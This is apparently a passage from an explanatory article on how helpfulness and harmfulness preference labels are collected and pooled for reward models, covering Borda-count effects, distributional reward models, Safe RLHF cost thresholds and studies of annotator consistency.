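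| PKU-SafeRLHF | Single | 82.7% | 87.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Separate | 87.5% | 91.0% |

With the newer data, separate labels improved the win rate by about 5 points on helpfulness and 4 on harmlessness, but the training method also changed. Ordinary RLHF used the single labels to train one reward model. Safe RLHF used the separate labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harmfulness, then maximised the reward while trying to keep the cost below a limit. The cost model also learned from the safe and unsafe marks, which the ordinary reward model didn't use. The improvement could therefore come from the labels, the algorithm or the extra marks.

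Separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness don't guarantee good results, as the BeaverTails row shows. Chatbots trained on its separate labels won less often than those trained on the newer dataset's single labels. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in how people annotated them, and these differences seem to have mattered at least as much as separating the labels.

### What one score does with two criteria

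*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns when a developer pools helpfulness and harmfulness labels. The paper calls anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context", such as the annotator's identity or whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmfulness.

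They proved that the fitted scores put responses in the order of their Borda count, named after an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other responses:

Borda(*x*) = the average of P(*x* over *y*) over all the other responses *y*

The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often. In the antidepressant example, suppose annotators make no errors and answer "which is more helpful?" for 60% of labels and "which is less harmful?" for the other 40%. B beats A and D on both questions, and A beats D on both. The refusal, C, loses to every other response on helpfulness but beats them all on harmlessness, so it wins 40% of its comparisons.

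| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Wins against D | Borda count | Borda count without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (explains risks, sends to doctor) | 100% | – | 60% | 100% | 87% | 80% |
| A (tapering plan) | – | 0% | 60% | 100% | 53% | 30% |
| C (refusal) | 40% | 40% | – | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| D (stop at once) | 0% | 0% | 60% | – | 20% | – |

With all four responses in the data, the reward model scores the do-it-yourself tapering plan (A) above the refusal. If the developer leaves out D, the refusal scores higher, although 60% of labels still prefer the tapering plan to it. Including D helps the tapering plan because the plan beats D on both questions, while the refusal beats D only on harmfulness. So including a response that is more harmful than either of them can change whether the chatbot learns to refuse or to give out the plan.

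The ranking also depends on the share of each kind of label. If fewer than a quarter of the labels were about helpfulness, the refusal would rank first, ahead of even B. A developer who collects more harmlessness data to make a chatbot safer could therefore train it to refuse this question, even if no annotator changed their mind.

Pooling comparisons from people who weigh the same criteria differently has a similar effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary chatbot that advises students about applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for each of them and raises it by 20 units for each of the 20% of users from low-income families, average utility rises by 3.2 units. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving the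 grant out, so training on the reward model leads the chatbot to omit it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average utility from the winners of comparisons alone, however much data it has. This is because a user who strongly prefers a response gives the same answer as one who only slightly prefers it. Best-worst questions have the same weakness if people answer without error, since they too record only an order. The average may not always be the right goal for a developer, though, and the researchers point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

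As in voting, annotators can also gain influence by misreporting their preferences. Someone who wants the refusal to beat the tapering plan could claim to prefer D to the plan, which would lower the plan's Borda count. With a best-worst question, a single click falsely marking A as the worst response would place it below all the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling on real data by training reward models on the Anthropic comparisons. They used the models to score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often it gave the higher score to the response that annotators preferred on ordinary prompts.

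| Reward model | Trained on | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious scoring | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness data was at chance on helpfulness, whereas Bai and colleagues found accuracy well below chance. The two teams trained different language models, which may explain the difference. Neither result fits a simple reversal, which would put accuracy well above 50%. Accuracy at chance could mean that the two qualities are unrelated, but as the refusal example showed, it can also occur when they agree on half of the pairs and conflict on the rest.

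The last two rows use the method that gives the paper its title. A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the simplest version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. A response that does well on one criterion and badly on the other should get a large σ. The developer can then rank responses by a pessimistic score, such as the 1st percentile of the range. If A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, its 1st percentile is −2.5. A response B with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3 would score 0.1 and win easily.

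The results in the table come from a more flexible version that doesn't assume a bell curve. Without the pessimistic score, it chose harmful responses more often than the standard model did. With it, the jailbreak rate fell to about half the standard model's, but helpfulness accuracy dropped by 2 points. These figures cover only the reward models' choices between prepared responses, and the researchers did not use the reward models to train a chatbot.

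The range of scores can also reveal hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of total variation in utility that came from differences between responses rather than from the range within each response. For the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness data, 0.77 with harmlessness data and 0.53 with both. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning that annotators were applying different standards. When the hidden context is which question an annotator answered, storing the question with each answer is easier and more reliable.

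### Several rankings from one person

Testing whether a single utility explains the answers to two questions is easier when the same people answer both about the same responses. In CoVal, a public dataset from OpenAI, annotators rank four responses to a prompt by their own preference, then rank the same four by what would be best for the world. They can declare ties and mark any response as unacceptable.

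Fourteen annotators ranked responses to a prompt asking whether people should stop eating beef, once for themselves and once for the world. Eight gave the same order both times, and four others only added or broke ties. One of the remaining two ranked a response about culinary heritage first for themselves and last for the world.

That is one prompt, and asking the two questions together may make the answers more similar. One annotator wrote identical explanations for both rankings. Neither question asks about harmfulness, and people might distinguish "helpful" from "harmful" more sharply than "best for me" from "best for the world".

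Economists have tested whether people's choices about holidays and train journeys reflect one scale or two, and researchers could use this data to run the same tests on AI responses. Several people judge the same four responses, so researchers can estimate utilities for each response from each ranking. They could also train a reward model on only the top and bottom of each ranking and measure how much worse it performs without the middle. This would show how useful best-worst answers could be, but not how people would answer a real best-worst question, since these annotators had to think about all four positions.

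The marks for unacceptable responses may be the most useful part of the data. Twelve of the 14 annotators gave last or joint last place in their personal ranking to a response telling people to give up beef. Eight of them marked it as unacceptable and four did not, a difference that their rankings alone would not have shown.

### Why harm needs a threshold

Comparisons rank responses against each other but don't show whether any of them is acceptable. This is a bigger problem for harmfulness than for helpfulness. A user loses little if a chatbot sends the most helpful of four mediocre answers, but could get hurt if it sends the least harmful of four dangerous ones. Developers therefore need to know which responses are safe to send, as well as which are safer than others.

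The harm labels that Atil and colleagues collected show how easily rating and ranking can be confused. For each prompt, students gave 0 to any of the three responses that was not harmful and numbers from 1 to 3 to the harmful ones, with 3 for the most harmful. A 1 could therefore mark the least harmful response when all three were harmful (labels 1, 2 and 3) or the most harmful when the other two were harmless (labels 0, 0 and 1). The paper describes the task both as rating and as ranking, which may have added to the confusion.

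Suppose a student judges our tapering plan, A, alongside B and C. If the student considers B and C harmless, A gets a 1 as the only harmful response. If A appears with D and an even more dangerous response, it also gets a 1, as the least harmful of the three. A developer who read the 1 as a fixed amount of harm would miss the difference between these cases.

Atil and colleagues avoid standard correlations because of this problem, but they also report an average label for each of the three models they tested, and those averages are hard to interpret. The share of responses labelled 0 is clearer, because 0 means the same thing in every set.

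The share of harmless responses ranged from 39% to 51% across the three models. If these shares were independent, all three responses would be harmless for about 8% of the study's 984 prompts, or roughly 80. The true number is probably higher, because a prompt that fails to provoke one model is more likely to fail with the others. For each of these prompts, a best-worst question with no separate mark for harmless responses would still force annotators to choose a "most harmful" one, which would be misleading.

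Some developers now use different data formats for helpfulness and safety. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described training two reward models for its reasoning model R1. It trained the helpfulness model on pairs of responses, with another DeepSeek model choosing the better one, and the safety model on individual responses labelled as safe or unsafe.

Ji and colleagues combined the two formats in their cost model. Comparisons teach it which of two responses is more harmful, and the safety marks teach it where zero should be. If *C* is the cost that the model gives a response, and *s* is 1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe, the safety marks add this term to the loss for each response:

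−log σ(*s* × *C*)

Here σ is the logistic function. An unsafe response adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2, and 2.13 if its cost is −2. Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below it.

To check the threshold, the researchers asked people to grade the safety of further responses, with grades of 3 or below counting as unsafe. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, the same point at which people had separated unsafe responses from safe ones.

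### How stable are harm judgements?

A threshold is only useful if people apply it consistently. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many answers in preference datasets don't reflect real preferences. Some annotators have no opinion but answer anyway. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and might form a different one the next day.

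Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, the dataset of slider ratings described earlier. One annotator three times saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with an ordinary greeting, and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as answers with no real opinion behind them, and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. They based the distinction largely on whether the content gave people anything to have an opinion about, so it is partly interpretive.

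PluriHarms is a 2026 dataset in which people rated how harmful *prompts* were, on a scale from 0 to 100. They did not rate responses or compare anything. The ratings are therefore evidence about how stable people's judgements of harm are, but they can't show whether pairwise or best-worst questions work better.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked at seven pairs of similar prompts that the same people had rated. They considered the two prompts equivalent in three of the pairs, but 16.7% of the time a person's ratings of those two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

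The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by 13.2 points on average. When the researchers dropped the annotators with high inconsistency, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

The paper's summary describes the 13-point figure as how much the average rating shifts when people are dropped, but the analysis reports it as the gap between the two halves. If the halves are the same size and a developer drops the less consistent one, the average rises by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points. The 18.6% figure is still large enough to matter, because for nearly one prompt in five, the label depended on which annotators the developer trusted.

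Filtering annotators for consistency doesn't necessarily improve the labels. Someone who rates almost every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour strict annotators regardless of how carefully they judge. Strictness and careful judgement could be hard to tell apart in data from a scale with fixed ends. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

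Consistency checks also miss differences in how annotators understand the question. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If each applies their own meaning consistently, both would pass a test that repeats questions, yet pooling their answers would create the same hidden context as pooling two different criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria and using statistical tests to find items that work differently in different groups.

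In each of the other four pairs of prompts in PluriHarms, the researchers expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful. Ratings contradicted the expected order by more than 15 points in only 7.9% of cases. People may therefore be more consistent about which of two things is more harmful than about how harmful each one is. If so, comparisons would capture the more stable part of the judgement but leave out the threshold, which safety training needs. Seven pairs of prompts are too few to establish this, and the two percentages use different cut-offs.

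A developer could check this with responses instead of prompts by showing some annotators the same best-worst sets a few days later, in a different on-screen order. If each annotator also marked the unsafe responses both times, the developer could see whether the best-worst picks or the safety marks changed more often. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that repeating even a small share of items can give useful information about whether the answers are valid, so the check need not add much to the cost of collection.
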